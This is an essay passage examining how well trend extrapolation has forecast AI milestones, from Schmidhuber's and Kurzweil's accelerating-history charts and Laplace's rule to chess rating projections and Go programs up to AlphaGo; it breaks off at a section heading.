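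The prediction for 2015 is also hard to judge because it specified no event, only that some computers would by then match brains in raw computing power. Something important enough to count as a success happens near almost any date, so someone who wants one can point to AlphaGo, which came a few months late, or to the program that beat a trained person at sorting photographs in 2015.

In his essay *2006*, on the history and future of AI, Schmidhuber (2007) extended the pattern to the whole of human history. He counted back in 80-year lifetimes from a limit he calls Omega, at about 2040. Modern humans started to leave Africa 2⁹ lifetimes before Omega, or about 41,000 years. The time left before Omega then halves with each milestone, from the bow and arrow (2⁸ lifetimes) to agriculture (2⁷), writing and the first cities (2⁶), and eventually post-war society (one lifetime) and the personal computer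 and the Web (half a lifetime). The next step was due around 2020, when he expected many computers to have much more raw power than a brain. The one after that was due around 2030, and he asked whether self-improving programs would then begin a runaway evolution.

He gave each date an error bar of "not much more than 10 percent", which allows some 4,000 years either way for the departure from Africa and about four years either way for the Web. Some events miss by more than that. The Web came 50 years before Omega instead of 40, a miss of 25%. The Reformation, which he dates to around 1516, is 18% off its place at 2³ lifetimes before Omega, or the year 1400. That entry also includes the Mongol Empire, Chinese and European exploration, guns, Western printing and the beginning of the Scientific Revolution, and an entry with so many events will usually have one close to the predicted date.

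The error bars also mean that few of the entries bear on the forecast. If the limit were 2006, the year he was writing about, instead of 2040, every date on the list would shift by 34 years. That is well within the 10% allowance for the first seven entries, so forty thousand years of history fit either date equally well. Only the last four entries, from the Enlightenment onwards, distinguish between them.

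Schmidhuber himself suspects that memory creates the pattern, which is a damaging objection. People and history books may give equal space to each doubling of distance into the past. The period between two and four lifetimes ago would then get as many pages as the period between one and two lifetimes ago, although it is twice as long. If each period has room for one great event, the intervals between remembered events will halve towards the present, even if important events happened at a steady rate.

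Schmidhuber gives the example of a historian in 1525 who looks back at Western printing (around 1444), the rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. The second gap is half the first, so by the formula for the limit, history should have converged in 1516 + 24 = 1540. He also disclosed that he was born in 1963 and would like to see Omega, which might lead him to notice patterns that suit him and miss others. In an update, Schmidhuber (2012) repeated both the claim of convergence and the doubt about it.

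In principle, the two explanations make different predictions. If history really is converging on 2040, a historian at any date who listed the right events should find the same limit. If memory creates the pattern, the limit should always fall a little after the historian's own time. The historian of 1525 is imaginary, so that example shows only how the illusion could arise. To test whether it did, one could collect lists of great events written in, say, 1600, 1750 and 1900, and fit the rule to each.

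### Kurzweil's chart

The best-known chart of accelerating events is "Countdown to Singularity", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil used in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to argue that a period of extremely rapid technological change is coming. Each point is a major event in biological or technological evolution. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it was until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten, and the points lie close to a falling straight line.

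The writer Kevin Drum noticed that the line stopped some 30 years short of the present. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended it and found that the singularity should be "right on our doorstep", not 40 years away. Kevin Kelly went further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, arguing that the same chart drawn in 1800, when radio was invented, or when cities appeared would have shown the singularity arriving at that time.

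The objection rests on simple arithmetic. A straight line with the right slope on these axes means that each gap is a fixed fraction of the time between the event and the present. If that fraction is half, an event 1,000 years ago is followed by events 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The gaps shrink by a constant ratio, and the events converge on whatever date the person drawing the chart chose as the present.

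Kelly's conclusion that the singularity is always near goes somewhat further than this supports. If the events on the chart were the right ones and had fixed dates, a person in 1800 would have had only the older points, and measuring their ages from 1800 instead of 2005 would bend the line. The bend would be tiny for events millions of years old and large for recent ones. Choosing new recent events that seemed important in 1800 would straighten the line again. So the objection is strongest when combined with Schmidhuber's point about memory.

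In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil agreed that nobody should extend the chart's line, because the chart plots time on a logarithmic scale. He said it shows only past acceleration. To make a forecast, one should plot calendar time on a linear axis and the gap between milestones on a logarithmic one, and even then check that something will keep the trend going.

This reply is better than it may appear, because changing the axes changes the rule. On Kurzweil's preferred axes, a straight line means that gaps shrink by a fixed proportion per year rather than per milestone. As the gaps get shorter, less time passes between milestones, so each gap shrinks by a smaller proportion than the one before, and the milestones continue indefinitely instead of converging on a date. For the four AI landmarks, the best-fitting line of this kind halves the gap about every 7.5 years.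 It puts the fifth milestone in mid-2024, the sixth in early 2026 and the seventh in 2027. Its R² is 0.96, against 0.98 for the per-milestone rule, under which the series ends in mid-2023. Three gaps are too few to choose between the two rules.

The reply doesn't address how the events on the chart were chosen. Kurzweil used lists from many sources to show that the pattern did not depend on one person's choices. Schmidhuber pointed out that the historians who made those lists were all contemporary and so presumably shared a bias towards the recent past, which pooling their lists would not remove.

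A forecast of unlimited exponential growth can still be checked against events. Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster whose milestone data Kurzweil drew on, became one of his critics. In an essay on Kurzweil's book, Modis noted that the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the entire twentieth century, and that such events were already overdue when he was writing. Although 2025 was a busy year for AI, it would be hard to argue that it produced more milestones of comparable importance than the century that produced nuclear energy, the transistor, the discovery of DNA's structure and the Internet.

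### The same kind of list, with the opposite forecast

Modis thinks that the gaps are about to get longer. His list of 14 turning points since humans tamed fire, discussed earlier for how he compiled it, ends with the emergence of AI in 2023. To project it, Modis defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds to human affairs multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all 14 are equally important. It follows that

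complexity added = constant / gap to the next milestone

so that a short gap counts as a large increase in complexity. He fitted a bell-shaped curve to these increases, with the number of the milestone on the horizontal axis instead of the year. Milestones near the top of the bell have the shortest gaps, and on the far side the gaps grow again. In the version based on all 128 of his collected events, the milestone after AI comes in 2052, the next in 2092 and the one after that in 2163. A version based on the 56 events that appeared at least twice gives 2050, 2085 and 2142.

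The projection depends mostly on the assumption that the milestones are equally important, because nobody measured complexity and the curve is fitted to the inverse of the gaps. The reason to expect a bell-shaped curve is an argument from physics that entropy, or disorder, rises along an S-shaped path and complexity is greatest about halfway up. One of his examples is cream mixing into a cup of coffee. Even if the argument holds there, that seems to be weak evidence that it governs the date of the next great invention.

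The fourteen milestones also provide less evidence than they seem to. Modis reported an R² of 0.985 and said that the points follow a plain exponential until the Renaissance and bend only from then on. The forecasts depend heavily on the last six milestones. In a related list of 28 milestones, *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) dates the Big Bang to 15.5 billion years ago, whereas the later paper gives the universe an age of 13.8 billion years. This error of 1.7 billion years in the first date makes practically no difference to the forecast.

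His method has had one test. In an earlier paper he used it to forecast that the milestone after the Internet, which he dates to 1995, would come in about 2033. AI was one candidate. He now dates that milestone to 2023, which makes the gap 28 years instead of 38. He responded by adding AI to the data and fitting the curve again, which moved the peak slightly later. Someone who believes progress is accelerating would say that a milestone arriving ten years early is what you'd expect if the curve wrongly predicts a slowdown, but one miss isn't enough to settle who is right.

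Schmidhuber's list and Modis's contain much the same history, from early humans through printing to the Web. Schmidhuber's converges in about 2040, while Modis's has its next event ten or twelve years later, with events becoming rarer after that. The lists overlap too much for the choice of events to explain the whole difference, most of which comes from the choice of curve.

### Laplace's rule

A more cautious forecaster can give up looking for a pattern in the gaps and ask only how often milestones have happened so far. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the standard way of turning such a record into a probability. If something has happened in S out of T trials, his rule of succession gives the chance of it happening in the next trial as

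(S + 1) / (T + 2)

The philosopher John Norton describes Laplace's own example, the sunrise. Laplace assumed that the sun had risen every day for five thousand years of recorded history, and put the odds of another sunrise at about 1.8 million to one. The added 1 and 2 keep the probability from ever reaching 0 or 1, so an event that has never happened still has some chance, and one that has never failed might fail tomorrow.

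For AI milestones, a trial could be a calendar year. Four of the 29 years from 1997 to 2025 contain a landmark, so the chance of one in any given later year starts at 5/31, or 16%. But the choice of a year is arbitrary, and the length of a trial affects the forecast. *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with an imaginary region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. If the decade is one trial, the chance of another decade without earthquakes is 2/3. If it is ten trials of a year each, the chance is 11/21, or 52%, and it falls towards 50% as the trials get shorter.

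Their solution is to drop trials and work in continuous time. Events happen at an unknown constant rate, λ. Before seeing any data, the forecaster gives λ a weight proportional to 1/λ, which has the useful property that switching from years to months changes nothing. Each completed gap of g years then multiplies the weight by λe^(−λg), and a stretch of q years with no event since the last one multiplies it by e^(−λq). After n gaps, averaging over all possible rates gives the chance of seeing nothing for another x years:

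(1 + x/T)^(−n)

This is the formula from the constant-rate rule, with one important difference. T now includes the quiet years since the last event.

By October 2026, about 4.1 years have passed since Stable Diffusion. If the forecaster counts nothing in that time as a fifth landmark, T grows from 25.3 to 29.4 years while n stays at 3. The even-odds date, which was early 2029 when calculated in August 2022, moves to spring 2034. It moves back by about five years because four years have passed without a milestone and the estimated rate has also fallen. The chance of a milestone in the next twelve months falls only from 11% to a little under 10%, so the quiet years are weak evidence that the rate has changed.

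Whether the years since the last landmark have been quiet also depends on what the list counts as a landmark. Modis ranks the emergence of AI in 2023 with the transistor and the printing press. If a forecaster accepts it as the fifth landmark, there are four gaps in the same 29.4 years, and the sixth landmark has even odds of arriving by early 2032.

The starting date makes a much larger difference. The count can begin at the first landmark, the second, or the start of the field, which has no agreed date. John McCarthy coined the name "artificial intelligence" in the mid-1950s, and 1956 is the date usually given. Schmidhuber prefers 1931, when the logician Kurt Gödel published a paper on the limits of proof and computation. In the table, n is the number of landmarks after the start of the count, and the chances given are for another landmark after October 2026.

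| Start of the count | Landmarks after the start | Years counted | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's paper, 1931 | 4 | 96 | 4% | 33% |
| The name "AI", 1956 | 4 | 70 | 5% | 41% |
| Deep Blue, May 1997 | 3 | 29 | 10% | 58% |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | 2 | 11 | 17% | 74% |

When a count begins at a landmark, Sevilla and Erdil recommend leaving that landmark out. The forecaster chose the starting date because the landmark occurred then, so the landmark isn't evidence of how often such events occur.

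Their real example, by contrast, was earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. From the last three, in 2010, 2014 and 2015, they calculated a 62% chance of another between mid-2022 and the start of 2030. From the last fourteen, going back to 1906, they got 56%. Extending the record from 12 years to 116 barely changed the answer, as it should if the rate is roughly constant. The AI landmarks fail that check badly. Either the rate has risen, or the lists leave out most of what people in 1960 would have called a milestone. Either way, a single constant rate is the wrong description.

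The rule is less cautious about things that have never happened. To make the formula work with no past events, Sevilla and Erdil add one imaginary success, and they recommend adding it in every case for consistency. This raises n by one and the ten-year chance in the Deep Blue row from 58% to 69%. They warn that the estimate will be too high wherever there is good reason to expect a long wait. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* criticizes the original version for the same problem, since it gives an unprecedented event a 50% chance in the first trial.

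Most of the AI abilities that people want dates for are unprecedented in this sense, including a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. With no successes in T years, the chance of one in the next ten years is 10/(T + 10). That gives 12% if we count from 1956 and 36% if we count from 2009, when Google began its self-driving car project. The second figure is higher only because the period without a success is shorter.

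## Chess, where a rating could be projected to a threshold

Chess is the best case for the other method, which follows a score until it crosses a threshold. The rules stay fixed, every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and people and programs can share one rating scale. There are also plenty of results. The Swedish computer-chess association, SSDF, based its May 2023 list on 162,991 games by 435 computers, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023).

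Forecasters also had a reason to expect steady progress. A chess program considers its own possible moves, the replies to each, its answers to those replies and so on, then picks the move that leads to the best position it can force. Each further level of looking ahead multiplies the work by some number b. A program with time to examine N positions therefore reaches a depth of about

depth = log N / log b

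A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, but programs can skip lines that can't affect their choice. Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that this alone cuts the effective branching factor, b, to about six. A computer six times as fast can therefore search one level deeper in the same time. If speeds double every 18 months, a sixfold increase takes a little under four years.

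In the 1970s Ken Thompson, who wrote the chess program Belle, measured how much searching one level deeper improves a program's rating by having versions of Belle play each other at different depths. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that he found a gain of about 200 points per level between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. At 200 points per level, a program that searches one level deeper every four years would gain 50 points a year, which is roughly how fast the best programs did improve. The match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out better software, and Grace roughly estimates that hardware accounts for only half of the progress. Still, a forecaster could see in advance that computers would keep getting faster.

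### The Swedish list, 1984 to 2018

The top program on the Swedish list was rated 1,631 at the end of 1984 and 3,502 at the end of 2018, a rise of about 55 points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* checks this series for discontinuities, which are jumps in a trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. Assuming a straight line, AI Impacts found none of ten years or more. The only jump it thought worth noting was in 2008, when the top rating went from 2,935 to 3,238. At the previous rate of 57 points a year, that rise would have taken more than five years, so the list was about four years ahead of its trend.

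In 2008, SSDF moved some of its leading programs from the type of computer it had used since 2001 to one with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores. Grace reports that the average program on the list gained 120 points. In the same period, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also jumped when it appeared, so most of the remaining 180 points probably came from Deep Rybka 3.

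The 120 points show how a change in the measurement can look like sudden progress. Computers got faster every year between 2001 and 2008, but this didn't raise the top rating until SSDF bought new ones, when seven years of hardware gains showed up at once. The top rating then stalled, and in 2013 it was 3,241, slightly below where 57 points a year from 2007 would have put it. A forecaster would have been wrong to treat the 2008 jump as the start of a faster trend, and also wrong to conclude in 2013 that chess programs had stopped improving, because the top rating rose another 261 points in the next five years.

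Grace found other rating changes that can't reflect real changes in playing strength. The top rating on the Swedish list sometimes falls, although the best available program can't get worse while older ones still exist. On another list, all the leading programs lost about 200 points at the start of 2012, presumably because the list's maintainers had changed their method.

### Tying programs to the human scale

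Games between programs can't show how a human champion would rank among them. SSDF set the level of its rating list using several hundred serious games against people. In an explanation that Laight (1999) copied into an online discussion, *Chess Tiger*, SSDF acknowledged that meaningful games against people became harder to arrange as programs improved. The link between its ratings and the human scale was therefore weakest when programs were approaching the champion's level.

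SSDF repeatedly found that it had set its ratings too high. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page lists seven reductions between 1985 and 2000, totalling about 280 points, or five years of progress. The largest, of 100 points, came in 2000. Some months earlier, Laight had asked whether Chess Tiger could deserve a rating of 2,696 when only 11 people had a higher one. The program is rated 2,594 in the current series. The top rating falls by about 90 points during 2000 in the figures SSDF first published, but rises by 13 in the corrected series.

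Subtracting a constant may not have been enough. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that the list exaggerated the differences between programs, rating the top ones too high and the bottom ones too low, because they all had much the same strengths. According to ChessBase's *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, better hardware added 40 points a year on the list and better software another 30, but programs were clearly not gaining 70 points a year on people.

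The results against people were also uneven. According to ChessBase's *Computers vs computers and humans*, the strongest programs did worse than their ratings predicted when they were more than 100 points ahead, but better than predicted against people rated above 2,600. The human scale also exaggerates differences among weaker players as well as strong ones. Sonas (2024) found in *Sonas Final Report as of 11 JAN 2024* that people rated below 1,400 scored more than their ratings predicted against opponents rated about 1,400.

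### A projection from 1993

To see how much these faults matter to a forecast, suppose somebody at the end of 1993 wants to know when a program will match the world champion. In the corrected series, the year-end ratings from 1984 to 1993 are 1,631, 1,827, 1,827, 1,923, 1,993, 2,027, 2,138, 2,127, 2,174 and 2,235. Kasparov had by then become the first player to pass 2,800, so 2,800 is a reasonable threshold.

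The best-fitting straight line through the ten ratings rises 60.9 points a year and reaches 2,264 at the end of 1993. The threshold is 536 points higher, so the line crosses it 8.8 years later, in late 2002. If the ratings scatter randomly around the line, the 90% range for the crossing runs from the end of 2000 to early 2005.

A calibration error shifts the projected date by the error divided by the slope. At 60.9 points per year, a 100-point error shifts the date by about 1.6 years.

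| Calculation | Date of crossing |
|---|---|
| Corrected ratings, threshold of 2,800 | Late 2002 |
| All ratings 100 points higher | Early 2001 |
| All ratings 100 points lower | Mid-2004 |
| Leaving out 1984 | Spring 2004 |
| Threshold of 2,851, Kasparov's later record | Summer 2003 |

A forecaster in 1993 would have had only the uncorrected ratings, so their calculation would have been closer to the row with higher ratings. The error may have been larger than 100 points. The list rated its leader at 2,439 in April 1995, while the corrected series has only 2,306 for the end of that year. If Tomic was right that the list exaggerated rating differences, the crossing would also come later than the line shows. If 100 points on the list were worth only 80 on the human scale, the last 536 points would take 11 years instead of 8.8.

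The outcome was close to the forecast. In 2003 Shredder 7.04 became the first program on the list to pass 2,800, with a rating of 2,810 according to ChessBase, though it slipped to 2,791 by the end of the year. No program passed Kasparov's record until 2006, three years later than the line implied. The matches against people that Regan lists fit these dates well. In 2002 a commercial program drew with Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, and in 2003 commercial programs drew twice with Kasparov. In 2006 one of them beat Kramnik 4–2.

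But Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov more than five years before the projected crossing. The best program on the Swedish list at the end of 1997 was rated 2,418. It should have scored about 0.6 points in six games against a player rated 2,800, while Deep Blue scored 3.5 against Kasparov. IBM had built special chips to generate and evaluate moves, whereas SSDF tested programs on computers that ordinary people could buy. The projection was good for the SSDF ratings it was based on, which did not include Deep Blue.

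Deep Blue played too few games for a precise rating, so Regan estimated the players' ratings by comparing their moves in the 1997 match with those a much stronger program would have chosen. The estimates were 2,850 for Deep Blue, plus or minus 190 points, and 2,585 for Kasparov, plus or minus 260. Kasparov may have played far below his usual standard during the match, which no trend in computer ratings could have predicted.

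### The forecasts people made

In a 1957 talk, which he published jointly with his colleague Allen Newell, Simon predicted a computer champion within ten years. Judged by the date of Deep Blue's match, he was thirty years too early. In 1957 there was no series of ratings to project. If the program of that year did play at around 800, reaching a champion's level of about 2,700 by 1967 would have required a gain of 190 points a year, nearly four times the 50 points a year that programs went on to achieve. At the slower rate, they would have reached that level in 1995, although the figure of 800 is too uncertain to give that date much weight.

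David Levy, a Scottish chess master, took the opposite side. In 1968 he bet that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. This was also a judgement rather than a projection, since the world federation did not adopt Elo ratings until a few years later. Levy won comfortably, with the program Chess 4.7 scoring 1.5 points in their six-game match in 1978. A test of chess positions soon afterwards suggested a rating of about 2,050 for its successor, compared with Levy's 2,380. It took another ten years for a machine to pass 2,400. In 1989 Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, beat Levy 4–0.

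By 1990 forecasters had data, but they still disagreed. Hans Berliner and colleagues, who had built the first machine to pass a rating of 2,400, ran many games between versions of a program. They concluded that searching deeper without adding chess knowledge would not lead to world championship level "in any foreseeable time". Feng-hsiung Hsu and the rest of the Deep Thought team projected that a search of 14 or 15 levels, with promising lines followed much further, would reach a rating of 3,400. Regan places Deep Blue between the two forecasts. Berliner's forecast applied only to programs given no more chess knowledge, so Deep Blue's win seven years later does not strictly refute it, but the win did prove wrong anyone who had taken the forecast to mean that no computer would become champion soon.

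The two teams disagreed about how quickly the gains from depth would diminish. Plotting ratings by year avoids that question. In 1994 L. Stephen Coles calculated that the best programs had gained about 40 points a year since 1960. Moravec put Deep Thought II, an improved version of Deep Thought, near 2,700 in 1994. At 40 points a year, it would have reached 2,800 around the start of 1997, a few months before Deep Blue won. This result is less impressive than it looks, because Moravec published his figure in 1998, after the match. His chart also supports the trend less well than that calculation does. The machines up to Deep Thought II lie close to a straight line, but Deep Blue is well below it, at 2,700 to 2,750.

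Of the two forecasts made before there were ratings to plot, one was wrong by decades and the other won the forecaster a bet. Extrapolating the ratings gave dates within a few years of the event. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Simon, because he was predicting ten years ahead when the field had just begun, while a forecaster in 1993 already knew of a machine that could beat grandmasters.

### What counts as a straight line

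In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used the same steady rise to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines at an accelerating pace. Writing for CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, he pointed out that computing power had grown exponentially, and the performance of algorithms in a similar way, while chess ratings rose only in a straight line. Designing machines might have similarly diminishing returns. If the rate at which intelligence I grows is proportional to its logarithm,

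dI/dT ∝ log I

then I grows roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. Felten thought this plausible, but he did not claim to know that machine design works like chess. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues more broadly that the case for a rapid explosion rests on growth assumptions with too little support.

Some readers objected that the straight line comes from the choice of scale. The odds of scoring against a fixed opponent are 10^(D/400), where D is the rating difference, so gaining 50 points a year multiplies the odds by about 1.33 annually. Measured by these odds, chess programs improved exponentially. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten accepted that such a scale, which he called ExpElo, makes exactly the same predictions about games as Elo. Any steadily rising measure can be turned into an exponential one, and vice versa. He preferred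 Elo because chess officials had chosen it to rate human players long before this debate, and because the American federation divides players into equal 200-point classes.

One reader replied that chess results only rank players, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, though he thought that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of photographs a program gets wrong. This seems to weaken his argument considerably, because whether gains are "merely linear" depends on how much intelligence a rating point represents, which chess officials can't settle by convention. Grace had made the general point in 2013 that when progress slows on one measure, it always accelerates on some other.

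The choice of scale is less arbitrary for a forecaster, though, because it changes which straight line one draws, even if it doesn't change when programs overtake the champion. If one converts the ten ratings from 1984 to 1993 into odds, a straight line fitted to those odds reaches the equivalent of 2,800 in about 2245. Elo was the better scale to project because the points had already followed a straight line on it.

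Even on that scale, ratings couldn't rise forever, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten, drawing on Regan's research into how often programs make mistakes, put the limit at around 3,600. He gave the example of a player who errs in half of her games. Against a perfect opponent she would draw the other half and score at least 25%, so she can't be more than about 200 points below perfection. He expected ratings to level off within a few years, and they did. The top rating on the Swedish list was 3,573 in 2020 and 3,586 in 2023, when SSDF stopped publishing it. Had it kept rising by 55 points a year from 2018, it would have reached about 3,780 by then.

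This is saturation, the point at which the best systems score so near a test's maximum that it no longer measures progress. The maximum chess rating is still a guess. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026) puts it at about 4,000, arguing that chess is a draw with perfect play and that a strong enough player can always avoid losing.

### A date for chess and nothing else

Early researchers had hoped for much more than a chess champion. Claude Shannon, who described in 1949 how a computer might play, admitted that the problem had no practical importance but hoped it would help with others "of greater significance". According to a history of the field by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which Muehlhauser quotes, the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior".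 They expected to find general principles of intelligence in chess and apply them elsewhere.

If they had been right, the rating trend would have been a rather good forecast of general AI. But search was enough for chess, and the trend was regular because programmers could keep improving search in small steps for decades, using ratings to check whether each step helped. The resulting programs played only chess. Rybka, for example, could not play checkers even at a beginner's level.

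## Go, where methods and budgets changed

Chess ratings rose steadily because search kept turning faster computers into stronger play. For decades, Go programmers had no method that did the same. A search program has to evaluate the positions it reaches, and in chess a rough count of the pieces is a useful guide. A single Go stone has almost no value by itself, because its value depends on how it connects with the others. Ito's *ディープラーニングを用いたコンピュータ囲碁* ("Computer Go Using Deep Learning") describes how people thought it almost hopeless to write a formula for scoring Go positions.

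The first Go program dates from 1968, according to AI Impacts. In 1996 the leading program lost all three of its games against young players, although each opponent gave it a head start of eleven stones. The following year, two months after Deep Blue's victory, a *New York Times* article suggested that computers might need a hundred years, "maybe even longer", to beat people at Go, as Wei recalls in *Notch one more for computers*.

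### Measuring strength in stones

The difference in strength between two Go players can be measured by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. Amateur ranks are about one stone apart, running down through the kyu grades to 1-kyu and then up from 1-dan. Professionals have a separate set of dan ranks, which are much closer together.

computer-go.info's *Human-Computer Go Challenges* lists games between people and leading programs since 1986. The early ones were mostly for prizes from Taiwan's Ing Foundation, which offered 100,000 Taiwanese dollars to a program that could beat strong young players with 17 stones, rising to 40 million for winning a match with none. Programs won the first four prizes, the last of them at 11 stones in 1997. They then lost all nine of their games at nine stones between 1998 and 2000, when the contest ended.

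To put all these games on one scale, computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats a 9-dan professional as an amateur 9-dan, each professional grade as a third of a stone, and a handicap of n stones as worth n − ½. If a program wins about half its games at that handicap, then

program's grade = opponent's amateur grade − (n − ½)

where 1-dan counts as 1, 1-kyu as 0 and 2-kyu as −1. In March 2012 the Japanese program Zen beat a 9-dan professional, Masaki Takemiya, with four stones. That puts Zen at about 9 − 3.5 = 5.5, between 5-dan and 6-dan. The same calculation for other notable wins gives a rough history:

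| Win | Program's grade | Stones gained per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Goliath, 17 stones from young 5-dans, November 1991 | 12- to 13-kyu | – |
| HandTalk, 11 stones from trainee professionals, November 1997 | 5- to 6-kyu | 1.2 |
| MoGo, 9 stones from an 8-dan professional, August 2008 | 1-kyu | 0.4 |
| Zen, 4 stones from a 9-dan professional, March 2012 | 5- to 6-dan | 1.5 |
| DolBaram, 4 stones from a 9-dan professional, March 2015 | 5- to 6-dan | 0 |

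Grace estimated in 2013 that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. That is a fair average, but the rate varied widely.

The early figures are especially unreliable, because players familiar with a program could exploit its habits. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur who had spent many games studying HandTalk's weaknesses, gave it a handicap of at least 17 stones and won. By the formula above, that result rates the program about 16 stones lower than its prize-winning games the year before did. He played the commercial version, which may have been weaker, but hardly by 16 stones.

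### Random games, then a stall

Faster processors did little to improve Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, according to computer-go.info. The programs could not identify good positions, so searching further ahead helped little.

Monte Carlo tree search got round this by playing games out to the end. From the current position, the program plays thousands of quick, largely random games, or playouts, and counts how often each first move leads to a win. Nobody has to write a formula for judging an unfinished position, because anyone can count the score of a finished one. The program doesn't divide its playouts equally. In the version called UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006, it next tries the move with the highest value of

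w/n + c√(ln N / n)

where w is the number of wins after that move, n is the number of playouts that used it, N is the total number of playouts from the position, and c is a constant that the programmer chooses. The first term favours moves that have done well and the second favours moves that the program has rarely tried. It applies the same rule to the replies and so builds up a tree of promising lines.

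More computing power now helped again, because it allowed more playouts. The benefit shows in Zen's rank on KGS, a public Go server that ranks its players automatically. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* gives that rank as 1-dan in 2009, 3-dan in 2010, 4-dan in 2011 and 5-dan in 2012. Programs were improving quickly. In December 2010 John Tromp, an amateur 2-dan, beat the program Many Faces of Go 4–0 to settle a $1,000 bet. Thirteen months later he played a rerun against Zen and lost 3–1.

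Players who watched this expected it to continue. When a version of Zen reached 6-dan in fast games in March 2012, yoyoma (2012), in *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, asked forum members when a program would hold 7-dan. Of the 27 who voted, 22 predicted it would happen within two years, and one commenter wrote that even two years would be a major slowdown. It took nearly four years, until January 2016, and nobody had chosen the poll's option for three to five years.

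Progress had stalled soon after the vote. *囲碁に対する2つの情報工学的アプローチ* (Araki, 2017), a doctoral thesis on computer Go, describes rapid gains after 2006 and then hardly any between about 2012 and 2015. In March 2015 the American Go E-Journal (2015) still put Zen at 5- or 6-dan on the KGS Go server. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI, 2015) put the best programs at the same level when it advertised a match that spring, and noted that programs for shogi, or Japanese chess, already matched professionals. In the match, Zen lost to a 2-dan professional despite a three-stone handicap in its favor.

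### The forecasts

Several people had by then put a number of years on the arrival of a program that could beat the best players:

| Made | Forecaster | Expected wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | *New York Times* article | Perhaps 100 years or more | 2097 or later |
| 2011 | A player on a Go forum | Maybe 10 years | 2021 |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | 4 years | 2015 |
| May 2014 | Rémi Coulom | About 10 years | 2024 |
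| Early 2015 | Michael Bowling | At most 5 years | By early 2020 |

The forum player was replying in yoyoma's earlier thread, *Computers reach 5d on KGS*. The last three forecasts come from *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote just before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. All three forecasters were experts. Yamashita wrote the Go program Aya, Coulom wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, and Bowling had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker.

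Bowling gave only a maximum, so any date in the next five years would have proved him right. He also had evidence that Coulom lacked. The *Wired* article for which Coulom was interviewed came out on 12 May 2014, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"* (2014). That December, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey described a neural network that had learned from professional games to choose moves without search. It beat the traditional program GNU Go in 86% of games, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

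Only Yamashita extrapolated a trend. Brundage reports Yamashita's answer, 2015, without the working, but Zen's ranks on the KGS server allow a similar calculation. A straight line fitted to 1-dan in 2009, 3-dan in 2010 and 4-dan in 2011 rises 1.5 grades a year and reaches 9-dan, the server's highest rank, in early 2014. At Grace's long-run rate of one grade a year, a program ranked 4-dan in 2011 would reach 9-dan in 2016. Yamashita's date falls between these two.

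Yamashita's forecast was off by only one year, but this makes the method look better than it was. Programs hardly improved for about three of the years his forecast covered, and then a jump made up the difference. A forecaster who repeated the projection in March 2015 would have had more data but done worse. Programs had gained about 5.3 stones since August 2008, or 0.8 a year, and needed another 3.5 to match a 9-dan professional. At that rate, they would have done so in mid-2019.

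### What AlphaGo added

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks: a policy network to pick out promising moves and a value network to estimate who is winning. DeepMind first trained a 13-layer network on about 30 million positions from 160,000 KGS games between players ranked 6-dan to 9-dan, then improved the system by having it play against itself. Other researchers had already published networks that could predict professional moves, and the best matched the professionals' choices 57% of the time. According to Ito, the surprise was a network that could evaluate positions, which had seemed hopeless.

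AlphaGo was also a much larger project than its rivals. Grace had found that individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most Go programs, whereas AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20. *Hundred and eleventh KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2015) lists between 6 and 20 processor cores each for Aya, DolBaram, Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic for neural networks.

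DeepMind measured how much hardware mattered by running AlphaGo on different amounts of it, with two seconds per move. The smallest version, with 48 CPUs and one GPU, had an Elo rating of about 2,200, while the largest were well above 3,000. A gap of 800 points means the stronger version should score 99% against the weaker one. Going from one GPU to 280 is about eight doublings, so each doubling added roughly 100 points. Grace reported gains of around that size per doubling for earlier Go programs, though the gains shrank as the programs got stronger.

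### How far ahead of the trend?

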